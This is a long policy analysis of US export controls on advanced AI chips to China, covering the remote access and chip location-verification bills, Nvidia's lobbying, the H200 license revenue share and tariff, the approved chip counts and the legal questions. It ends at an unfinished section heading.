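Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A narrow definition could leave some ways of renting computing power outside BIS's authority, and few people other than cloud firms and specialists would notice.

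After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still pending in late June 2026, when the lobbying group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate has apparently not voted on it since.

BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 covers much of the same activity by controlling the chips rather than the rental. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's limit on supplying Chinese companies applies to the combined capacity of data centers that operate as one network, and to data centers that take on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Operators must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, so part of the 2024 identity check has returned for data centers overseas.

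On its face, the new rule doesn't cover chips that stay in American data centers, even if a Chinese company rents them over the internet. This gap matters a great deal to American cloud firms. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate these rentals too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to security. The exemption lets cloud firms abroad keep serving some large Chinese retail and social media companies. However, the chips that run recommender systems can also train language models, and BIS will depend partly on the cloud firms to report how the chips are being used.

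### When a split restrains the largest firm

The interests of chip firms and cloud firms depend on what the rule restricts.

| Type of rule | Nvidia | Large American cloud firms |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling chips to China | Loses customers | Gain chips while supply is short |
| Licenses for data centers abroad, with American firms exempt | Loses some foreign buyers | Gain an advantage over foreign rivals |
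| Limits on renting to Chinese companies | Loses demand from the data centers that serve them | Lose customers |
| Identity checks on all foreign customers | Little direct effect | Bear the cost, but more easily than small rivals |

The entries on renting are inferences from how the companies earn money. They suggest that Nvidia and the cloud firms would be allies on rental rules, since both earn money when a Chinese company rents a GPU. Microsoft opposed Nvidia over the GAIN AI Act, but a regulator would be wrong to expect the same help with the Remote Access Security Act.

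Even on sales to China, cloud firms and chip firms disagree only while chips are scarce. If TSMC could make enough chips for everyone, Microsoft would gain little from keeping them out of China and would have no reason to offend Nvidia, its main supplier. An agency that relies on Nvidia's customers to argue for strict limits may lose their support just when Nvidia has the most spare chips to sell to China.

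Rivals also need to be able to speak openly and reach the person who decides. Amazon and Microsoft are large and well connected, so Olson's problem of small, unorganized opponents doesn't explain their defeat. The Senate passed a bill they supported, but the White House then lobbied against it. Opposition from large customers did not change the result, but it probably made Nvidia work harder to win, and it gave senators evidence that Nvidia's account of supply was open to dispute.

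A rival is most useful as a check on a dominant firm when it supports a restriction that would serve the public even if the rival gained no special benefit. The backlog test meets this standard reasonably well, because it would have kept some chips out of China no matter who bought them instead. The licensing exemption does much worse. It would have made it easier for American cloud firms to enter foreign markets and left BIS with fewer applications showing where their chips were going, although the annual checks would have replaced some of that information.

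Since then, BIS has granted a little of what each side wanted. Nvidia can apply to sell H200s to China, subject to a condition about American supply, and American cloud firms can receive chips in Malaysia or Brazil without a license if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). There is no evidence that the companies negotiated this with each other, but it is roughly what they would have agreed on. It does nothing for the start-ups and universities Banks cited when he introduced his bill.

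## What became of the bills on chip location checks?

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, is about where chips go after they are sold, while the GAIN AI Act would have governed who could buy them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of GPUs, and others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data center.

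This bill has done better than the GAIN AI Act. On December 3, 2026, congressional leaders got the last approval they needed to put it in the annual defense bill. That took 19 months, and much of the argument was over the engineering question of whether a chipmaker can tell where its chips are. Nvidia was best placed to answer but said very little in public.

### How a timed signal locates a chip

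GPS is poorly suited to checking a chip's location because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply to a "landmark" server at a known location. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometers away.

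Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip is within 600 kilometers, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers away. A round trip to Shenzhen would take nearly 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, and longer in practice, because signals move through optical fiber at only about two thirds of that speed.

A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network can also cause delays. The signature stops the smuggler from having another computer in Malaysia answer in the chip's place. Forwarding the number to the chip in China doesn't help either, because the travel time delays the reply.

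Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fiber, 20 miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centers in Singapore from each other.

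The method has two larger gaps. A chip that never replies might be in China or just unplugged, and someone has to go and look to find out. Location checks can catch smuggling but not remote access, so a chip in the right building in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company is renting it.

### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, and eight House members introduced theirs on May 15, 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes a requirement that chipmakers include location technology in their chips before exporting them. The rule would have taken effect 180 days after the bill became law.

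The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described amateur, quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or pass on abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip. Commerce would choose whether to use software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which would satisfy the law.

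The options differ in who supplies the facts:

| Method | Source of the facts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed signal | The chip and the landmark server | Shows distance only, and only if the chip replies |
| Inspection or inventory at the buyer's site | The inspector | A buyer who knows the date can prepare for it |
| Company attestation | The company itself | Worth as much as the company's honesty |

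The committee text calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that this doesn't guarantee surprise visits, which are standard in nuclear inspections, so a smuggler could borrow or move chips before the inspector arrives. That's a fair reading, although Commerce could make the visits random.

If Commerce settled for attestations, BIS would be relying on the companies it is supposed to check. A timed signal would give BIS evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, as long as someone other than the chipmaker runs the servers or can audit them. So the bill could make BIS either more or less dependent on Nvidia, and Commerce, which Nvidia lobbies heavily, would decide which.

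The Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch, a feature that would let someone disable a chip remotely. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who later cosponsored the act, had wanted something close to one. In early May 2025 he told Reuters that he was planning a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up, but the act includes only the tracking.

### The route to the defense bill

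The idea had some early support in the White House, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for officials to explore using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. But that summer the administration was also loosening its controls on some Nvidia chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Transformer that location checks only make sense if the government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring.

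The bill's sponsors eventually turned to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. Jensen Huang then resigned in November, and news emerged of his affair with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the scandal revived the chip bills.

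House and Senate leaders agreed to include three of them, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to approve, according to Faisal. Besides the Chip Security Act, the package contains:

- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a say over some other licenses;
- the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

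Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would let it do so with American permission.

None of this was law on December 4, and the negotiators had not yet published the final text. The measures were in a much better position than the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators dropped at this point a year earlier, because this time the leaders of both chambers had agreed in advance. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the money for defense and the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 percent. He campaigns on the issue, and his estimate may already be out of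 date because it appeared on the day Scott gave his approval.

### Backdoors, lost trust and untested technology

In the summer of 2025 the Chinese authorities questioned whether Nvidia's chips were secure. Nvidia replied that they had no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that building these into GPUs was a bad idea. That's hard to dispute, since criminals and foreign spies could also use a secret way into a chip. But the bill doesn't require a kill switch or a backdoor. A timed signal doesn't expose the data a chip is working on or the chip's exact position, and Commerce could satisfy the March text by sending inspectors, without changing the chip.

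Nvidia has reason to worry about future requirements. Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, which the system would verify before the chip could connect. A foreign buyer told that the American government only wants to know which country a chip is in might reasonably ask what it will want later. This concern is a good argument against the 2027 bill but a much weaker one against the current bill.

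The more serious commercial objection is that location checks could reduce trust in American chips abroad. If foreign governments see the chips as surveillance devices, some may turn to Huawei, a risk critics also saw in the Diffusion Rule's caps. Whether that happens depends on how buyers react, which the bill's text can't settle, though Huawei's short supply again limits how many could switch.

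Some buyers may even prefer tracked chips if they arrive sooner. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, where BIS now requires licenses for most shipments. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new rules were an extra burden on honest customers, but his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped them get approval. This is only one reseller's view, but his reasoning probably applies to any buyer who has nothing to hide and is waiting for a license.

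The Semiconductor Industry Association focused mostly on a different claim, that nobody knew whether the technology worked. In July 2025 it signed a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee with the trade group TechNet and others. They called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

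The bill's supporters had several replies. Engineers had already demonstrated the timed signal on Nvidia H100s. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the bill, objected that the trade groups wanted the technology validated at global scale before Congress required anyone to deploy it, which nobody could do. It also quoted Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop."

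The argument over timing was closer. Changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, so 180 days would have been far too short if any were needed. But James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that Nvidia's documentation showed the necessary key was already in its processors, in which case a firmware update would be enough. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that the work could take as little as six months and that the update might cost less than $1 million. It also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, Nvidia's sales of its less advanced chips to China were $2.4 billion in a single recent quarter.

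The association's objection to the original bill was reasonable. A demonstration on a few H100s doesn't show how well the system would work in badly connected data centers, or if a smuggler extracted a chip's key and installed it in a computer in Malaysia. The objection is much weaker against the March text, which requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law and allows audits, which are established and tested. If timed signals turned out not to work, Commerce wouldn't have to require them.

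### What Foster says Nvidia told him

On November 12, 2026, the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately conceded that the company could implement chip tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his account of Nvidia's reaction whenever technical safeguards came up: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster added that the company never put anything in writing.

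Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to comment or confirm the account. A month earlier, when the magazine asked whether Nvidia's monitoring software could help prevent smuggling, the company did not answer directly. It sent a statement saying that governments and the media had found only insignificant diversion of its products, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

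This account comes only from Foster, who cosponsors the bill and is preparing a stricter one. He also chose to speak on a day when Nvidia was in no position to argue with a congressman. But his account is plausible because it fits both the remark that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes and what independent experts told Reuters in 2025. They agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips.

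Nvidia and its association could also both have been honest. The association speaks for many companies, some of which may find the task harder than Nvidia does, and "potentially infeasible" could mean many things. But Congress had the association's doubt in writing, whereas Nvidia, if Foster remembers correctly, had reassured only a few people in a meeting.

That difference matters a lot to a legislature. Suppose a senator thinks that working location checks would prevent $300 million of harm, while a failed mandate would cost exporters $200 million in delays. She should support the bill if she thinks the checks have more than a 40 percent chance of working. The sponsors' assurances might bring her to 80 percent. To change her vote, an opponent only has to bring her below 40 percent, not convince her that the checks will fail, and a letter from chipmakers might well do that. Even if it doesn't,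 she may decide that a longer deadline and a more flexible text would be prudent.

Congress had some technical expertise to draw on. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and he could tell when an engineer was describing something easy, which very few members can do. Outside researchers also supplied a good deal of information, and CSET concluded in September 2026 that the timed signal would be the most cost-effective option. But they couldn't supply what only Nvidia knows, such as how well its keys resist tampering and how many chips in the field could run the update. Foster says he did not ask why Nvidia wasn't already tracking chips voluntarily, which seems a missed opportunity. A committee could have questioned Nvidia about all of this under oath in 2025.

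If the bill passes, the feasibility clause will require Commerce to decide what was feasible on the day it became law, and the obvious people to ask are Nvidia's engineers. Laffont and Tirole's model implies that Congress should let less depend on the agency's report, but the March text makes more depend on it. Congress could have avoided this by making the timed signal the minimum and letting Commerce grant exceptions in public, with reasons.

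### Who paid for the arguments

At the hearing on December 3, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. Two days earlier, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) had reported a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run that effort and also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he had long been a board member. CBS's sources said he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would write the rules under the Chip Security Act.

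These sums may count some of the same money, so adding them together would be a mistake. They also don't show how much anyone spent against the Chip Security Act, because American lobbying disclosures list the bills a company or association lobbied on but give one total for the quarter without dividing it between bills.

Teter's two roles matter more than the exact amounts. The industry appeared to divide the work as Bombardini and Trebbi's findings suggested, with the association leading on location checks and Nvidia on the GAIN AI Act. But when an Nvidia executive helps steer the association, a legislator who hears from both may think two independent sources agree. Congress should therefore have given the association's view less weight as a second opinion, even though Teter may not have written the phrase "potentially infeasible" and the other members may have agreed with it.

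Some supporters also had a commercial interest in the bill. Six companies that specialize in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing it, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argued that it would close loopholes and make American chip companies more competitive. They would presumably also win contracts from it, particularly if Commerce chose inventories and physical tracking over a signal that Nvidia could provide for free. Their claim about competitiveness deserves as much suspicion as Nvidia's claim about lost trust, but their evidence that tracking works is more credible because they do it for a living and a customer could check it.

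Two other backers sell neither chips nor tracking, so they had less at stake commercially. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argued for the bill at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the Senate's most liberal members, also supports it. Their agreement despite such different politics is some evidence that the bill had a public purpose.

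### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free, open-source tool that customers use to monitor the health of their GPUs across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates location from signal delay and from data the servers report about themselves, much as the bill's supporters had proposed.

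On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud firms that mainly rent out GPUs. It gave no start date. Nvidia said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is probably no more than a few percent of Nvidia's chips in use, given the industry's total of roughly 20 million H100 equivalents.

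The announcement nearly ends the argument over feasibility, because a company can't easily tell Congress that a technology may be impossible while making its own customers use it. Huang also changed his position on smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, but at the December hearing he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

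The tool falls well short of substituting for the law. It would be mandatory for only one class of customer, while the smuggling Grunewald describes begins with shell companies and distributors, which may never run a cloud service. Nvidia can change the terms at any time, and nothing obliges AMD to offer a similar tool. The customer runs the software, so BIS would also need assurance that a dishonest customer couldn't falsify the software's reports.

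The tool could still shape the law. If Commerce has a year to choose a mechanism and Nvidia's is already running on hundreds of thousands of chips by then, adopting it will be the easy choice. BIS would get location data quickly and cheaply through a system that Nvidia designed and updates. AMD would have to build an equivalent or ask for different treatment.

### How far the industry moved the bill

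The industry association is on record asking for a feasibility review before any legislation, which in practice meant no bill for some time. Nvidia never endorsed the bill, but it left most of the public opposition to the association.

The text moved in the industry's direction. The deadline doubled from 180 days to a year, and a requirement for location technology became a choice that includes audits. Rehman assumes that pressure from the association explains the longer deadlines, and that may well be right. But sponsors often loosen a bill to win votes in committee, and some engineering objections to 180 days were sound enough that a careful drafter might have made the same change without lobbying. The industry appears to be losing on the larger question, since it wanted no mandate and will probably get one.

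The delay may have done more harm than the changes to the text. A 2025 Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At that rate, another $2 billion would get through during the extra half year added to the deadline. If location checks would have stopped only a quarter of that, the longer deadline would give Chinese buyers about $500 million more in chips. The true rate may be lower, because those three months could have been unusual. No one knows how much sooner Congress would have acted if Nvidia had said openly in 2025 what Foster says it told him privately.

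This looks more like weak capture than anything else in the bill's history, but the evidence on causation is thin. Months before the scandal, the committee had passed the bill and senators were already trying to attach chip measures to the defense bill, so it would be too cynical to conclude that only a scandal could overcome Nvidia's lobbying. But although the technology had not changed, Scott first publicly supported the measures in December, and Nvidia first required the use of its tracking software for smuggling checks at the end of November, both within three weeks of Huang's resignation.

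## How were the China chip licenses and the revenue share negotiated?

The Chip Security Act needs votes in both chambers of Congress, so its opponents have had to make at least part of their case in public. Selling chips to China requires only a license, which the executive branch can grant without a vote. In April 2025, Nvidia could no longer freely sell the H20 in China. By January 2026, it had a way to sell the much faster H200 there, under an arrangement in which the US government could take 25 percent of the revenue. President Trump and Jensen Huang agreed on that percentage between themselves, and Huang described the negotiation under oath in December 2026.

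### The H20 and the 15 percent share

In early April 2025, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. Officials had been preparing to restrict the H20 for months. According to WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, two unnamed sources said the White House put the plan on hold after the dinner. But later that month, BIS told Nvidia it needed a license after all.

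The restriction also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia estimated its cost at $5.5 billion (Fortune, 2025). Huang and other technology executives lobbied Trump to reverse the restriction, arguing that it shut American companies out of one of the world's largest markets and could push other countries toward Chinese AI.

In mid-July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare earth magnets, so Nvidia's lobbying was not the only pressure. BIS began issuing licenses in August, after Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the chip sales to China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had persuaded him to accept less.

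Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that the government was gambling with national security to raise money. The August deal raised very little. The Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the US government published no rule on how Nvidia and AMD should pay. But the deal did establish that a company could pay for permission to export, and the next negotiation started from that precedent.

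### From 50 percent to 25

The H200 was a much larger concession. Its TPP is the same as the H100's and more than six times the H20's. But it was two years old by then and a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

After meeting with Trump on December 3, 2025, Huang told reporters he didn't know whether China would accept the H200 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips*, 2025). Five days later, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip.

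On December 1, 2026, Huang told the chairmen and senior Democrats of two House committees how the revenue share was set. CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* notes that this was his first appearance before lawmakers since he had been ousted and reinstated. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Huang said that Trump started at 50 percent, that he thought this was too high and suggested 15, and that Trump then decided on 25, which he accepted. Huang said Nvidia would have liked a lower figure, but the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us."

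Huang's testimony had large gaps. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the two chairmen complain that he could not recall basic facts about his own company. White House lawyers had emailed his team beforehand, asking him to consider how his answers might affect foreign policy and national security, though his lawyer said they had not told him to withhold anything. The percentages are probably still right, because the final figure was already public, 15 percent was the H20 rate, and Trump had described the August deal in much the same way.

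Negotiating the rate did not reduce the security risk, because any help an H200 gives the Chinese military is the same whether the US government receives 15 percent of the price or 50 percent.

The administration did have a security argument for the sale itself. Trump decided that selling the chips carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to selling it enough to overwhelm Huawei. But Huawei's systems could substitute for Nvidia's only if Huawei could make enough of them, and the estimate BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had given Congress six months earlier suggested that it couldn't.

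### What the January 2026 rule requires

On January 13, 2026, BIS issued the rule that put Trump's announcement into effect. AM 590 The Answer's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* describes the rule as new security requirements that essentially cleared the H200 for sale. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, an exporter has to meet several conditions.

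The chip must fall under the rule's limits on speed and memory bandwidth, which allow the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's much faster B200.

For each product, the total computing power a company ships to China also can't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If Americans have bought a million H200s, Nvidia can send China up to 500,000. The exporter must also show that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips or factory capacity for American customers, much as the GAIN AI Act would have required.

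An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. The exporter must also certify that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips from military users.

These conditions rely heavily on information from the companies. Nvidia's records show how many H200s it has sold in the United States and how many American customers are waiting for them. The Chinese buyer knows who is using its data center. Only the laboratory result comes from an outsider, and it measures the chip's speed, which is the least disputed fact because the chip has been on sale for two years.

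### How a tariff collects the money

The laboratory test has another use. The day after BIS issued the rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that includes the H200, with exemptions for chips that will stay in American data centers. The money is collected in four steps:

1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings them into the United States, because BIS requires a test there.
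3. The customs service charges 25 percent of their declared value.
4. The laboratory tests the chips, and Nvidia ships them to China.

Without the test, Nvidia could ship the chips straight from Asia to China without paying an import tariff. Importers can reclaim the duty on many goods they later re-export, so the arrangement works only if Nvidia can't reclaim it on these chips.

A tariff also differs slightly from a share of revenue because it is based on the chip's value at the border. If Nvidia declared an H200 at $20,000 and sold it in China for $25,000, a 25 percent tariff would be $5,000, or 20 percent of the sale price. A dispute over how to value a chip could therefore be worth as much to Nvidia as several percentage points of the rate Huang negotiated with the president.

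### Bargaining over customer checks

Nvidia kept negotiating after the rule took effect. In late January 2026 the government said it would approve a license for sales to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Two weeks later Nvidia still had not agreed to several conditions, including the know-your-customer requirement as drafted, according to a Reuters report summarized in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). That requirement was meant to keep the chips from China's military.

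Semafor reported on November 13, 2026, that Nvidia had objected to customer checks, and BIS replied that such talks with applicants are routine. BIS has a point, because an applicant may know that a condition is impossible to carry out, and officials would rather hear that before issuing the license. Even with nothing to hide, Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since a Chinese cloud firm that has to disclose its customers to an American supplier may prefer to buy from Huawei.

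Still, routine talks have a different effect when so few companies apply. If 300 exporters each negotiate over the wording of a license, the agency can compare their complaints and settle on a standard text. Only Nvidia designs the H200, so agreeing on wording with Nvidia comes close to letting it help write the rule for that chip. Laffont and Tirole's model suggested that companies would fight hardest over information, and this dispute was over information about who the final users are.

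BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance by May, so somebody had made a concession. If BIS weakened the requirement to satisfy Nvidia, that would be some of the best evidence of capture in the history of the chip rules. Comparing the January draft with the final license would show whether it did, but neither is public.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler also pushed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports despite objections from other departments, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Those departments review applications so that Commerce, which also promotes American exports, doesn't decide alone. Kessler may have been carrying out the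 president's decision, but overriding the objections would still have defeated much of the review's purpose.

### How many chips BIS approved

The public normally doesn't see license data, but on November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

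EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names buyers for all of AMD's chips and just under half of Nvidia's.

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | none listed | 75,000 |
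| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | none listed |
| Others, by subtraction | about 308,000 | none |
| Total | about 580,000 | 300,000 |

The number 75,000 comes up so often that officials were probably using it as a ceiling for each buyer. That ceiling would have been loose, since ByteDance and Tencent each got 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD through a subsidiary. It would also have been high, because 75,000 H200s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under six weeks.

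The cap on sales relative to the American market may restrict AMD more tightly. If all 300,000 of its chips were MI325Xs, AMD would need to have shipped 600,000 of them to American customers, a large number for a company that is a distant second in the market. BIS may therefore have approved more AMD chips than the company could legally ship.

*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) notes that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying American chips, and the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses. The listings are still awkward because the rule's main customer check is supposed to keep chips away from the military.

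The tables, dated May 11, 2026, list the transactions as approved but not shipped, and nobody has published a count of the chips that have arrived since. BIS approved only about a quarter of what companies asked for. That share could be low because officials turned down a great deal, because companies asked for more than they expected to get, or because some applications were still pending.

### What the government's share was worth

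Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026 (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If all of them were H200s and the US government received a full 25 percent, its share was $600 million. That would be about three times the $191 million or so that Congress gave BIS for all of fiscal 2025.

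Tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, and BIS receives only what Congress appropriates, so refusing a license application doesn't reduce the agency's budget. This is a real protection, because an agency funded by the proceeds would have a direct reason to approve sales. Officials who answer to the president can still face indirect pressure to approve sales if the president wants the revenue.

The sums are small for the Treasury. Four such quarters would bring in $2.4 billion, or about 0.05 percent of federal revenue. If all 580,000 approved H200s were shipped at an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would sell for $14.5 billion and yield about $3.6 billion. A president could claim credit for raising that much, but it is hardly enough to make the government depend on Nvidia's sales.

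There is some evidence that revenue was not the main motive. The administration has not allowed Blackwell sales to China, even though those chips would sell for much more than the H200 and Huang testified that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25 percent of those sales too.

### Is the charge legal?

Under the Constitution's Export Clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods, even though the tax also applied to other insurance. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports. The government had called the charge a fee for using the harbor, but the amount depended on the value of the cargo, not on how much the ship used the port. A charge of 15 percent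 of revenue also depends on value.

The government could best defend the August 2025 deal by arguing that H20s travel from Asia to China without entering the United States, so they may not count as goods exported from any state. Its other possible defense was that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, whereas a tax is compulsory. That defense is not very convincing, because the companies could not legally sell the chips without a license and the president had said what it would cost.

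The revenue share may also violate the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids charging any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. Paying to get a license looks like exactly what Congress meant to prevent. The government might reply that the 15 percent was a condition of the license and not a fee for handling the paperwork, but the law's wording is broad.

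The tariff was a much better design legally. Congress has let presidents restrict imports on national security grounds since 1962, the Export Clause does not forbid import duties, and the customs service collects this one independently of the license. A critic could answer that, because of the exemptions, the tariff falls mainly on chips that are about to be exported, so it is in effect an export tax collected a few weeks before export. It is also odd to tax chips on the grounds that importing them threatens national security and then approve their sale to China. Calling the payment a licensing fee, as Cameron does, would not help the government's case, and it is uncertain which side would win.

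A court may never decide whether the revenue share is legal. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious plaintiffs because they pay it, but suing would put their licenses at risk. Members of Congress usually can't sue over the arrangement, and members of the public can't easily show a personal injury. Sidak's answer to rent extraction is for the company to refuse and sue, but that works badly when the company wants the license more than it minds the charge.

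### The ballroom donation

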